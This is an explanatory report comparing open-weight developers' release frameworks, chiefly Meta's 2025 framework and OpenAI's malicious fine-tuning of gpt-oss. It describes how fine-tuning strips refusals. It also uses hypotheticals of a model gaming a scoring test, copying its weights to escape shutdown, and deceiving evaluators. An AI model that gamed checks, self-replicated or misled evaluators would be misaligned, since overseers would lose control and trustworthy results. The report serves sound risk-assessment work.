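# Misuse, autonomy and misalignment in open-weight developers' release frameworks

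## What does a release framework decide, and how does misuse differ from misalignment?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download, run and modify. A person with the weights and enough computing power can use the model without further contact with its developer. Examples include Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.AI's GLM. Developers often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and code. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, wrote that guide with Z.AI. A closed, or proprietary, model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API).

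A release framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it assesses and which results block a release or attach conditions to it. In 2025, Meta's framework, the best known from an open-weight developer, covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release covered similar risks. Both concerned people who would use a model to do harm. They included little or nothing about harm that begins with the model's own conduct, although several developers of closed models had covered it in their policies.

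### What publishing the weights changes

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. If gpt-oss-120b had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody could have withdrawn the copies already downloaded. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public.

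Release also weakens the safeguards. A developer usually protects a closed model in several ways: training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and staff who look for abuse and suspend accounts. The filters are separate programs, so anyone running a downloaded copy can switch them off. The refusal behavior is stored in the weights, but fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, can remove it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and other work in which the safety-trained model itself supplied the examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think developers can at best make harmful tampering onerous.

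The size of the largest models offers some protection, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill. But a capable team needs to remove a model's safeguards only once, and can then publish the result for people who couldn't have done this themselves.

Finally, the developer can't see how people use copies of the model that they run themselves. A company that serves a model through an API can check who its customers are and look for patterns of abuse. It can't do this for a copy on someone else's server, and often can't tell afterwards which model was used in an attack.

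The benefits of open release come from the same properties. Outside researchers can examine the model's internals, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and small developers can build on work they could not afford to repeat. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for instance, let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Withholding weights sacrifices these benefits, so a developer needs some way to decide when the danger justifies it.

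### From a feared outcome to a release decision

Frameworks use different terms but mostly follow the same sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes it well in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of its members' practice.

Developers start with a short list of outcomes they want to prevent. The Forum's criteria are that the harm is severe and large in scale, that a credible path leads to it, that the model adds to what existing tools allow, and that the damage could be sudden or irreversible. One of the Forum's examples is a cyber attack that causes a financial market crash.

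They then write threat scenarios, which describe how a model's abilities could lead to the outcome. In a scenario for the market crash, a moderately skilled criminal group might point a model at a clearing house's software. The model finds an unknown flaw without help and writes code to exploit it, and the group uses the code to halt settlement. Writing out these steps shows which ability the rest depends on. If the model cannot find flaws unaided, this group cannot carry out the attack, so that is the ability to test.

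The test should reveal the most the model can do. Evaluators therefore supply tools, careful prompts and sometimes extra training, a process called elicitation, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The standard is higher for an open release. A company serving a closed model can test the system as customers will use it, with filters and refusals in place. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight developer has to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights, which means attacking its own model first. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with malicious fine-tuning, in which evaluators train a model to be as capable as possible in a harmful domain.

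Next, the developer compares the results with a threshold. The Forum describes two kinds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model could enable extreme harm without additional safeguards. A deployment threshold is the amount of risk that may remain once the safeguards are in place. Both are usually stated in words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that frontier frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power. Much therefore depends on the judgement of people inside the company, and outside checks on whether companies keep to their frameworks remain limited.

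The developer can then release the model, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. Releasing with safeguards is difficult when the weights are open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises a four-level framework from G42, a company in Abu Dhabi. At the lowest level, basic safeguards are enough and open release is possible. The next level requires real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and access controls, none of which G42 could impose on downloaded copies. A test result that allows a developer to deploy a closed model with safeguards can therefore rule out publishing an open one.

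Tse and colleagues try to restore the middle course with slower forms of release, such as giving vetted researchers access or hosting the model through an API while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and added an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

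### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's ability to do a task, compared with the tools already available. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used uplift to define "High" capability in biology and chemistry. A model reached that level if it gave a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reproduces that definition beside those of other companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

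Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. If a free model already helps criminals find software flaws, releasing another equally capable model adds little risk.

An assessment of how much risk a model adds depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 5% chance of carrying out an attack with today's tools, and that ten new models appear in turn, each adding one percentage point. If each developer compares its model only with the one before, every release stays within a two-point limit, yet the group's chance rises to 15%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline prevents it, but then a cautious company holds back models while its competitors do not. When the Forum wrote, in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, which people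 could not already achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models.

This problem is worse for open weights because a release can't be undone. A closed model drops out of the baseline when its developer withdraws it, but a model with published weights stays in, and every later developer may cite it.

### Misuse, accident, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intends and the model helps cause. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material.

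In an accident, a failure causes harm that nobody wants, and the model has no contrary aim. For example, a company might fine-tune an open model on harmless data and weaken its refusals without noticing. Tse and colleagues list this among the accident risks of open release, based on experiments in which fine-tuning on common, benign datasets weakened models' refusals.

Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or takes actions that neither its developer nor its user intended. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a mild case. A severe one would be what METR calls deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' objectives while they monitor it but secretly pursues conflicting ones. This differs from an accident because the model would be working well towards the wrong goal, not malfunctioning.

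Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. A model that copied itself from server to server and earned the money to pay for them might reach that point if no operator could switch it off. The term does not cover an ordinary open release such as Llama's, because each person who runs a copy can still stop it, even though Meta cannot.

A single capability can matter to all four. Take again a model that finds software flaws unaided:

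| Kind of harm | How the ability could lead to it |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal has the model search a hospital's network for a flaw, then locks the records and demands a ransom. |
| Accident | An engineer tells the model to attack the company's own test server but mistypes the address, and the model breaks into someone else's. |
| Misalignment | A user asks for a program that scores better on a test. The model finds a flaw in the scoring software and changes the score. |
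| Loss of control | The model finds a flaw in the system that confines it, copies its weights elsewhere and keeps running after its operators shut down the original. |

A test of whether the model can find flaws would give the same result for every row. To tell the rows apart, an evaluator also needs to know what people intend and the model's propensity, which is how often it behaves in a given way when nobody has asked for harm, rather than whether it can. Uplift doesn't capture the misalignment row, because it measures assistance to a person, and nobody in that row wanted the result.

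Some frameworks contain an autonomy criterion, a threshold based on what a model can do without human direction, such as carrying out AI research or copying itself. This partly addresses misalignment, since it does not depend on a malicious user. However, it measures only ability, and a model that can copy itself may never do so.

The distinction between ability and propensity also affects which safeguards last after release. The most durable known defence for open weights is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, since fine-tuning cannot restore knowledge the model never acquired. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but does not produce durable safeguards for simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They also note that OpenAI's filtering was ineffective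 for gpt-oss, so even for fields of knowledge, success seems to depend on how developers filter.

The categories overlap in practice. Someone with the weights could deliberately run a model without oversight and instruct it to spread, which starts as misuse and could end as loss of control. Writers also define the categories differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three classes, malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Tse and colleagues analyse misuse and accidents but deliberately leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That judgement only compares open with proprietary release, so a developer choosing between publishing a model and not deploying it at all would also need to know how large the risk itself is. Tse and colleagues'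 guide does adopt a set of red lines from a companion framework, including loss of control, and calls for developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses one.

### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. The practice spread after 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as four developers that publish model weights: Meta, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised a safety framework before the next summit, held in France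 in February 2025.

In August 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies, according to the first edition of METR's comparison. By March 2025 four more companies had joined the original signatories, and METR counted twelve companies with published policies. The count was still twelve in December 2025. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six signatories of the voluntary commitments had no framework, including Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI).

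The AGORA archive of AI policy documents reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under these commitments, companies set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and state in advance what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they commit not to develop or deploy the model. The text does not list risk domains, and it does not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks, misalignment or loss of control. The closest passage concerns how well safeguards reduce the risks of a model's "foreseeable use and misuse". "Use" could include a model that misbehaves in ordinary use, but the text does not require companies to test for that. It also has no separate rule for open releases, and its provisions on protecting weights apply to unreleased ones.

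The governments were more specific in their own documents. The press release on the commitments gave one example of a risk to examine, misuse by "bad actors". As the summit closed, 27 nations agreed on a ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which describes that statement, listed help with building biological and chemical weapons among the severe risks. The statement also mentioned a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight. These documents did not bind the companies, which could choose their own risk domains. In its February 2025 framework, Meta chose cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

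## What did Meta's 2025 framework cover, and how did it decide a release?

Meta (2025) adopted version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025, shortly before the Seoul signatories' deadline. The framework covered Meta's most advanced forthcoming models and catastrophes that could result directly from developing or releasing one. Meta said it also assessed other risks outside the framework.

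Meta called its approach "outcomes-led". It started from six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked back to the ways someone could use a model to cause them. Some other companies set thresholds by how capable a model is at a task, such as finding software flaws. Meta reasoned that capabilities change quickly and have good uses as well as bad ones, while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same.

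| Outcome | The catastrophe | How a model could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 | Automated takeover of a company-scale network that follows best security practice | The model runs the whole attack, for example to demand a ransom, very quickly or for much less than criminals charge on the black market |
| Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software before defenders can patch them | The model finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more on average |
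| Cyber 3 | Widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams | The model runs scams from the first contact with a victim to moving the money |
| CB 1 | Spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small groups gain the scientific knowledge, or the ability to carry out complex laboratory work reliably |
| CB 2 | Spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group produces such an agent at scale, or makes a less harmful one equally dangerous |
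| CB 3 | Development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |

For each scenario, Meta gave examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need. For Cyber 1, the example was solving complex capture-the-flag challenges (exercises in breaking into computer systems) as reliably as a professional. Meta did not publish the full steps of its scenarios because it was still working out how to balance transparency and security.

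### What qualified as a catastrophic risk

A risk had to meet four criteria to come within the framework:

- **Plausible:** "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for the catastrophic outcome", with at least one scenario along it that Meta could simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be on a large scale, "devastating, and potentially irreversible".
- **Net new:** The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with existing tools and resources. The description includes the scale, the attacker and the cost, so an attack that only governments can afford today would count as new if a model brought it within reach of a small gang.
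- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the effects immediately, or the effects would be "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

None of these criteria requires a human attacker, so a model that escaped its operators' control could in principle meet all four. But the framework's appendix described threat modelling as working out how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce a catastrophe, and a threat scenario as an account of how those actors might succeed. Harm without a threat actor therefore had no scenario, and the thresholds did not cover it because they depended on scenarios.

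### The three thresholds

Early in development, Meta chose a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', to predict what the new model could do. It then tested an early version for the enabling capabilities and repeated the tests near the end of training. Meta used the results to assign the model to one of three levels.

A model was "moderate" if it would not significantly help anyone carry out a threat scenario. Meta could release it, with safeguards that depended on the test results and the type of release.

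Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk, meaning one that gave significant uplift towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta would limit access to a core research team while it tried to reduce the risk to moderate.

Meta's framework classed a model as "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the setting where it planned to use the model. Meta would then stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. It promised to protect such a model against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

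Meta set no numerical limits because it considered the science of evaluation too immature. Senior decision-makers approved the final judgement on uplift after hearing from experts, who could include people from outside the company. Meta also promised to weigh the benefits of models below the critical risk level, but its rule for high-risk models made no exception for very useful ones.

### How "uniquely enable" differs from uplift

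Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". A model was critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This definition requires the model to be necessary for the outcome, whereas uplift is a matter of degree.

In a hypothetical case, a model that raises a group's chance of carrying out an attack from 20% to 60% provides large uplift, but it is not uniquely enabling because the group might have succeeded without it. If the model instead raises another group's chance from zero to 10%, the increase is smaller, but the attack depends on the model. Under its rule, Meta would stop development in the second case and only forbid release in the first.

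Meta also used the standard to rule out danger. Each threat scenario covered an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if a model could not uniquely enable that part, the part was "still a barrier" and nobody could use the model to reach the outcome. This reasoning holds if the model is too weak, but not if another model already gets people past the same barrier. The new model would then not be unique, but it would not be harmless either. The outcome might also stop being "net new", and the framework allowed Meta to remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria.

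### One model, two dangers

For example, Meta might plan to publish a new model's weights and want to know whether the model could help untrained people carry out the laboratory work in CB 1. Meta would first check whether the model could reproduce complete laboratory protocols and interpret experimental data. If it did both well, Meta might run an uplift study in which fifty novices would attempt a harmless stand-in procedure with the new model, and fifty others would attempt it with textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

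Suppose 25 people succeed with the new model and 5 without it. Meta's decision-makers would probably call that significant uplift, which would rate the model high risk and block its release. Meta could train the model to refuse to help and test it again. But the framework required Meta to assess the model in the form it planned to release, and outsiders can remove refusals from published weights, so the model might well remain high risk.

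If Meta instead concluded that the scenario could not happen without this model, it would treat the model as potentially critical and pause development. It would then look for remaining barriers. For example, the novices might now have the skill but no way to obtain restricted materials. In that case, Meta would add a scenario covering the materials and repeat its assessment. The model's risk rating could then drop to high, but Meta would still not release it. If no barrier remained, Meta would keep development on hold until it found adequate safeguards.

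Now suppose the same model is told, in testing, to finish a programming job using a cloud account. In 3 runs out of 100, it also rents a second server, copies its weights there and starts the copy. Nobody asked it to do this, and nobody involved wants to cause harm.

None of the six outcomes covers this case. Cyber 1 is the closest, but its tests would detect skill at breaking into servers, and this model rented its server through an account it was allowed to use. Cyber 1 also compares the cost of an attack with black-market prices, which matters only if somebody wants to carry one out. An uplift study wouldn't help either, because no person is attempting anything. The copying would not occur without this model, but the "uniquely enable" test applies only to a listed scenario.

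Read literally, the rule makes this model moderate, because it gives no significant uplift towards any threat scenario. The prescribed action is release.

Meta had other ways to catch the problem. It held workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes, which it wrote might lie in "entirely novel risk domains". Self-copying could plausibly have qualified, because engineers can simulate it and copies might be impossible to recall. Meta would still have had to identify a path from the copies to a catastrophe. The leadership team that approved releases could also have asked for more tests. Both routes relied on people at Meta recognising the danger and deciding to act, whereas the framework fixed the response in advance for the six listed outcomes.

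### What Meta wrote about autonomy and deception

The main text of the 2025 framework does not use the terms "loss of control" or "misalignment". The framework mentions autonomy, deception and automated AI research, but only in connection with other subjects. Meta's April 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists loss of control as a new risk domain.

Meta's framework sets no threshold for autonomy itself, but lists it among the enabling capabilities for cyber attacks. Cyber 1 includes "autonomous cyber operations", and Cyber 3 includes the ability to "autonomously perform end to end tasks" that involve planning and using tools. In both cases, autonomy makes the model more useful to a criminal.

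In a passage on testing, Meta wrote that it wanted its test environments to account for "capabilities that might undermine reliability of results, such as deception". Meta had therefore considered that a model might mislead its evaluators, at least as a source of error in tests for other dangers. But it would not have rated a model high or critical risk for misleading them.

The framework treated automated AI research as a way to make a model more dangerous after release. For instance, an attacker might use a model's research skills to improve the model's hacking ability, and Meta said it would account for this when it assessed the listed scenarios. The ability to do AI research without human direction did not by itself cross a threshold.

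### The first criticisms

Three days after the framework took effect, the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release. It objected that Meta had considered only misuse and neglected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The objection is right about misuse. Meta's launch statement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), described threat modelling as anticipating how different actors "might seek to misuse frontier AI". But the objection overstates the neglect of agents, because the framework's cyber scenarios are largely about them, though they leave out an agent that causes harm nobody requested. Meta said it kept its list narrow to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes.

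The Center for AI Policy also found it unclear whether a model would be "uniquely" enabling if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. The appendix mostly resolves this. If a second model would do equally well, the scenario could occur without the first, so the first is not critical. For human experts, the answer depends on the outcome. The chemical and biological outcomes specify how skilled the attackers are. CB 1 concerns people of low or moderate skill, and experts' ability to make a weapon does not put one within the reach of these less skilled people. The cyber outcomes do not specify the attackers, but their scenarios require the model to do the work much more cheaply or quickly, so experts who could do it slowly and at the usual price would not count as an equivalent.

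Significant uplift was enough for Meta to keep a model in-house, even if the model was not unique in providing it. But Meta defined the control group in an uplift study as people with existing resources, including "existing AI models", and did not distinguish open models from closed ones. Some early critics feared that Meta could therefore use a competitor's closed model with safeguards to justify releasing an equally capable open model, and the 2025 text does not rule this out. The 2026 revision changed the "net new" criterion to compare outcomes with what people can achieve without general-purpose AI.

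Other companies also used a moving baseline. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep".

The Center for AI Policy also complained that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities for a threat before it crossed a threshold, so help with one important step would not count. This misreads the threshold, since a model could be rated high risk for significantly improving performance on key tasks, even if it didn't enable the whole scenario. But the complaint does identify a weakness in the screening. Meta's first round of tests checked whether a model had all the enabling capabilities, and Meta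 promised to evaluate the "uniquely enable" question further only for models that did. If a model was excellent at one step and poor at the rest, the framework left Meta to decide whether to run an uplift study.

Other early critics thought Meta could easily avoid the rule for stopping development. A model counted as critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk in the "proposed deployment context", so Meta could switch from open release to restricted internal use and continue development. That is a fair reading, but the loophole would not let Meta publish the weights, because Meta stated separately that it would not release a high-risk model externally. Meta also had little scope to reduce such a model's risk to moderate for an open release, because most of the safeguards it listed (fine-tuning, misuse filters, sanctions screening, geographical restrictions and staged release) lose their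 effect once the weights are public.

The permanence of an open release is harder to deal with. Meta prepared models for testing with the tools in "the current ecosystem", and it could take into account barriers such as a shortage of computing power or laboratory access. Those barriers may fall after release. Meta promised to monitor how people used its models and said it might re-evaluate some under later versions of the framework, but it could not recall the weights if a re-evaluation found greater risk. In its launch statement, Meta argued that openness improves risk assessment because outside researchers can examine the models. That is a real benefit, but if a model were dangerous, their findings would come too late to inform the decision to release it.

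Collman, Rogero and Brewer made a broader objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay on five companies' policies in a series hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued that a list of foreseeable risks cannot show that the total risk is acceptable, because the company may have missed something. They also pointed out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Meta's workshops and its attention to attackers' tools partly address these points, but the framework does not estimate the risk outside its list. Leaving out self-copying is a simpler failure than the one the essay mainly addressed, because other developers had already foreseen that risk and Meta could have included it without a method for discovering unknown risks.

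### The rule applied to Code World Model

In 2025, Meta used these thresholds for the open release of Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that writes and reasons about computer code. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, reported a "moderate" rating, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the evidence.

Meta compared CWM with Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, three other open-weight models. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security challenges, CWM solved 10 when allowed ten attempts at each, and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box, even with detailed information about the targets. In the chemical and biological tests, CWM scored at or below the level of the other models. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely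 to increase risk meaningfully beyond "the current ecosystem baseline".

The comparison shows that CWM added little to what people could already download. Meta did not run an uplift study with human participants, so it inferred the lack of significant uplift from benchmark scores. CWM's failures on the practice machines are stronger evidence than its ranking, because they suggest it was far from Cyber 1 regardless of how other models performed. Meta compared CWM only with open models, which avoids the problem of using a closed model with safeguards to justify releasing one without them.

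The tests had limits that matter for an open release. Meta gave the models only basic tools and 15 minutes for each attempt at a cyber challenge. It did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to reconcile with CB 2, whose attackers are well resourced and could hire such an expert. Meta acknowledged that fine-tuning would make the assessment more complete and said it intended to explore this in future. The tests were designed around Cyber 1, Cyber 2, CB 1 and CB 2, and left out large-scale fraud and novel biological weapons.

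Meta also ran a preliminary test of CWM's misaligned propensities, although the 2025 framework did not require one. CWM showed undesirable behaviour about as often as most of the open models it was compared with, but substantially more often than gpt-oss-120b. The "moderate" rating covered only the cyber, chemical and biological domains, and Meta had set no level of misaligned behaviour that would have prevented the release.

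## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss, and which risks did the test leave out?

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. Both are text-only models trained to reason through a problem before answering. The larger has 117 billion parameters, but OpenAI compressed it enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor, which means many people could realistically run and alter it.

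*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues objected that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often a model refuses dangerous requests. That refusal rate applies to the model as released, but an attacker can retrain the model.

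The study was part of a wider assessment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracked capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in a category when it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the unmodified gpt-oss-120b stayed below the indicative thresholds in all three categories. OpenAI then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether publishing the weights would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models.

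### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can gather specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker also has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker, using the company's most effective training methods, which few criminals could match.

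The attacker's budget could in principle cover the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b itself. OpenAI reports that the training took 2.1 million processor-hours, which comes to about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The assumption that the attacker could not train a model from scratch therefore depends heavily on the attacker's lack of expertise.

OpenAI cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests. The model's scores on general science questions stayed about as high. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version fine-tuned for biology scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

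OpenAI did not publish the modified models, and it described the training only in outline to avoid helping attackers.

### Results in biology

To increase the model's biological capability, OpenAI trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. In early experiments, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team added exercises in that skill. Most of the tests used harmless problems that stand in for steps in making a weapon.

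OpenAI compared the result with o3, one of its closed models, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | Above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
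| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Above the baseline (about 20%) | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the baseline (54%) | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols that experts have used themselves | Below the baseline (36.4%) | Lower | Significantly better |

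The fine-tuned model was strong on written knowledge and weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. Most of its improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. Taking its most common answer from several attempts at a question did not help.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues report that, on average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI rates the model's ability lower in the model card, which also covers SecureBio's longer tasks and manual probing, and says the fine-tuned model remained below o3 in reliability and depth. The claim that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 is an overall judgement, as the two were close on some biology tests.

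Wallace and colleagues also checked whether limiting biology in the training data had made the model safer. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half, but had not made the same cut for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The researchers removed refusals from both models and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had brought little protection. They suggest that an attacker might also gain little in the short term by putting such data back, but they did not test this, and they list the missing test as one way their study may have underestimated the model.

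OpenAI's conclusion covered chemical as well as biological risk. All the tests it reported in that category concerned biology.

### Results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. It also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and complete a multi-stage attack.

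Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error, leaving it 3 percentage points below o3's. Neither model completed any of the cyber ranges without hints.

The methods that had worked in biology helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such skills, and more practice at hacking did not improve them much.

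An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect of repeated attempts with this formula:

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here pass@*k* is the percentage of challenges the model solves at least once in *k* attempts, *p* is its chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how similar the attempts are. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent, and the model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If *α* is 0.5, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes, that chance is only 28%. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their measured scores that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying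 to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data contained no real examples of previously unknown software flaws and that they gave the model only basic tools. Other researchers have had better results with systems that divide an attack among several agents. The "worst case" in the paper's title is therefore the worst result one very capable team achieved with the methods it tried in 2025.

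### How the comparisons supported release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, had already found o3 below High in all three categories, according to the *o3 and o4-mini system card*. If gpt-oss is no more capable than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it should be below High too. The committee reached that conclusion about gpt-oss for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity.

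For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained to comply with all requests, so o3 did not lose points by refusing. Only gpt-oss received extra biology training, yet it still mostly scored below o3. This is good evidence that gpt-oss was the less capable model.

It is harder to tell how far below High o3 was. High capability in biology depends on how much a model helps novices, but Wallace and colleagues report benchmark scores and no trial with novices. METR, which reviewed OpenAI's methods, pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using except ProtocolQA. o3 also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added later. So the case that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High in biology relied heavily on troubleshooting tests.

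Unlike gpt-oss, ChatGPT Agent was treated by OpenAI as High in biology in July 2025, and so was gpt-5-thinking, a version of GPT-5 released in August. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and chose the High classification as a precaution. For a closed model, this meant turning on extra safeguards, but for gpt-oss it would have been a strong reason to withhold the weights. The gpt-5-thinking decision shows that OpenAI made such classifications partly by judgement, though not that it misjudged gpt-oss, which was less capable than o3 overall.

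OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models, since a model below High could still give attackers something they could not already download. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version generally scored highest among the open models, but by small margins. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

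OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the other open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. That strengthens its case that gpt-oss added little to what those models offered, since the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But the comparison covered only biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it had no equivalent evidence that gpt-oss's hacking ability added little.

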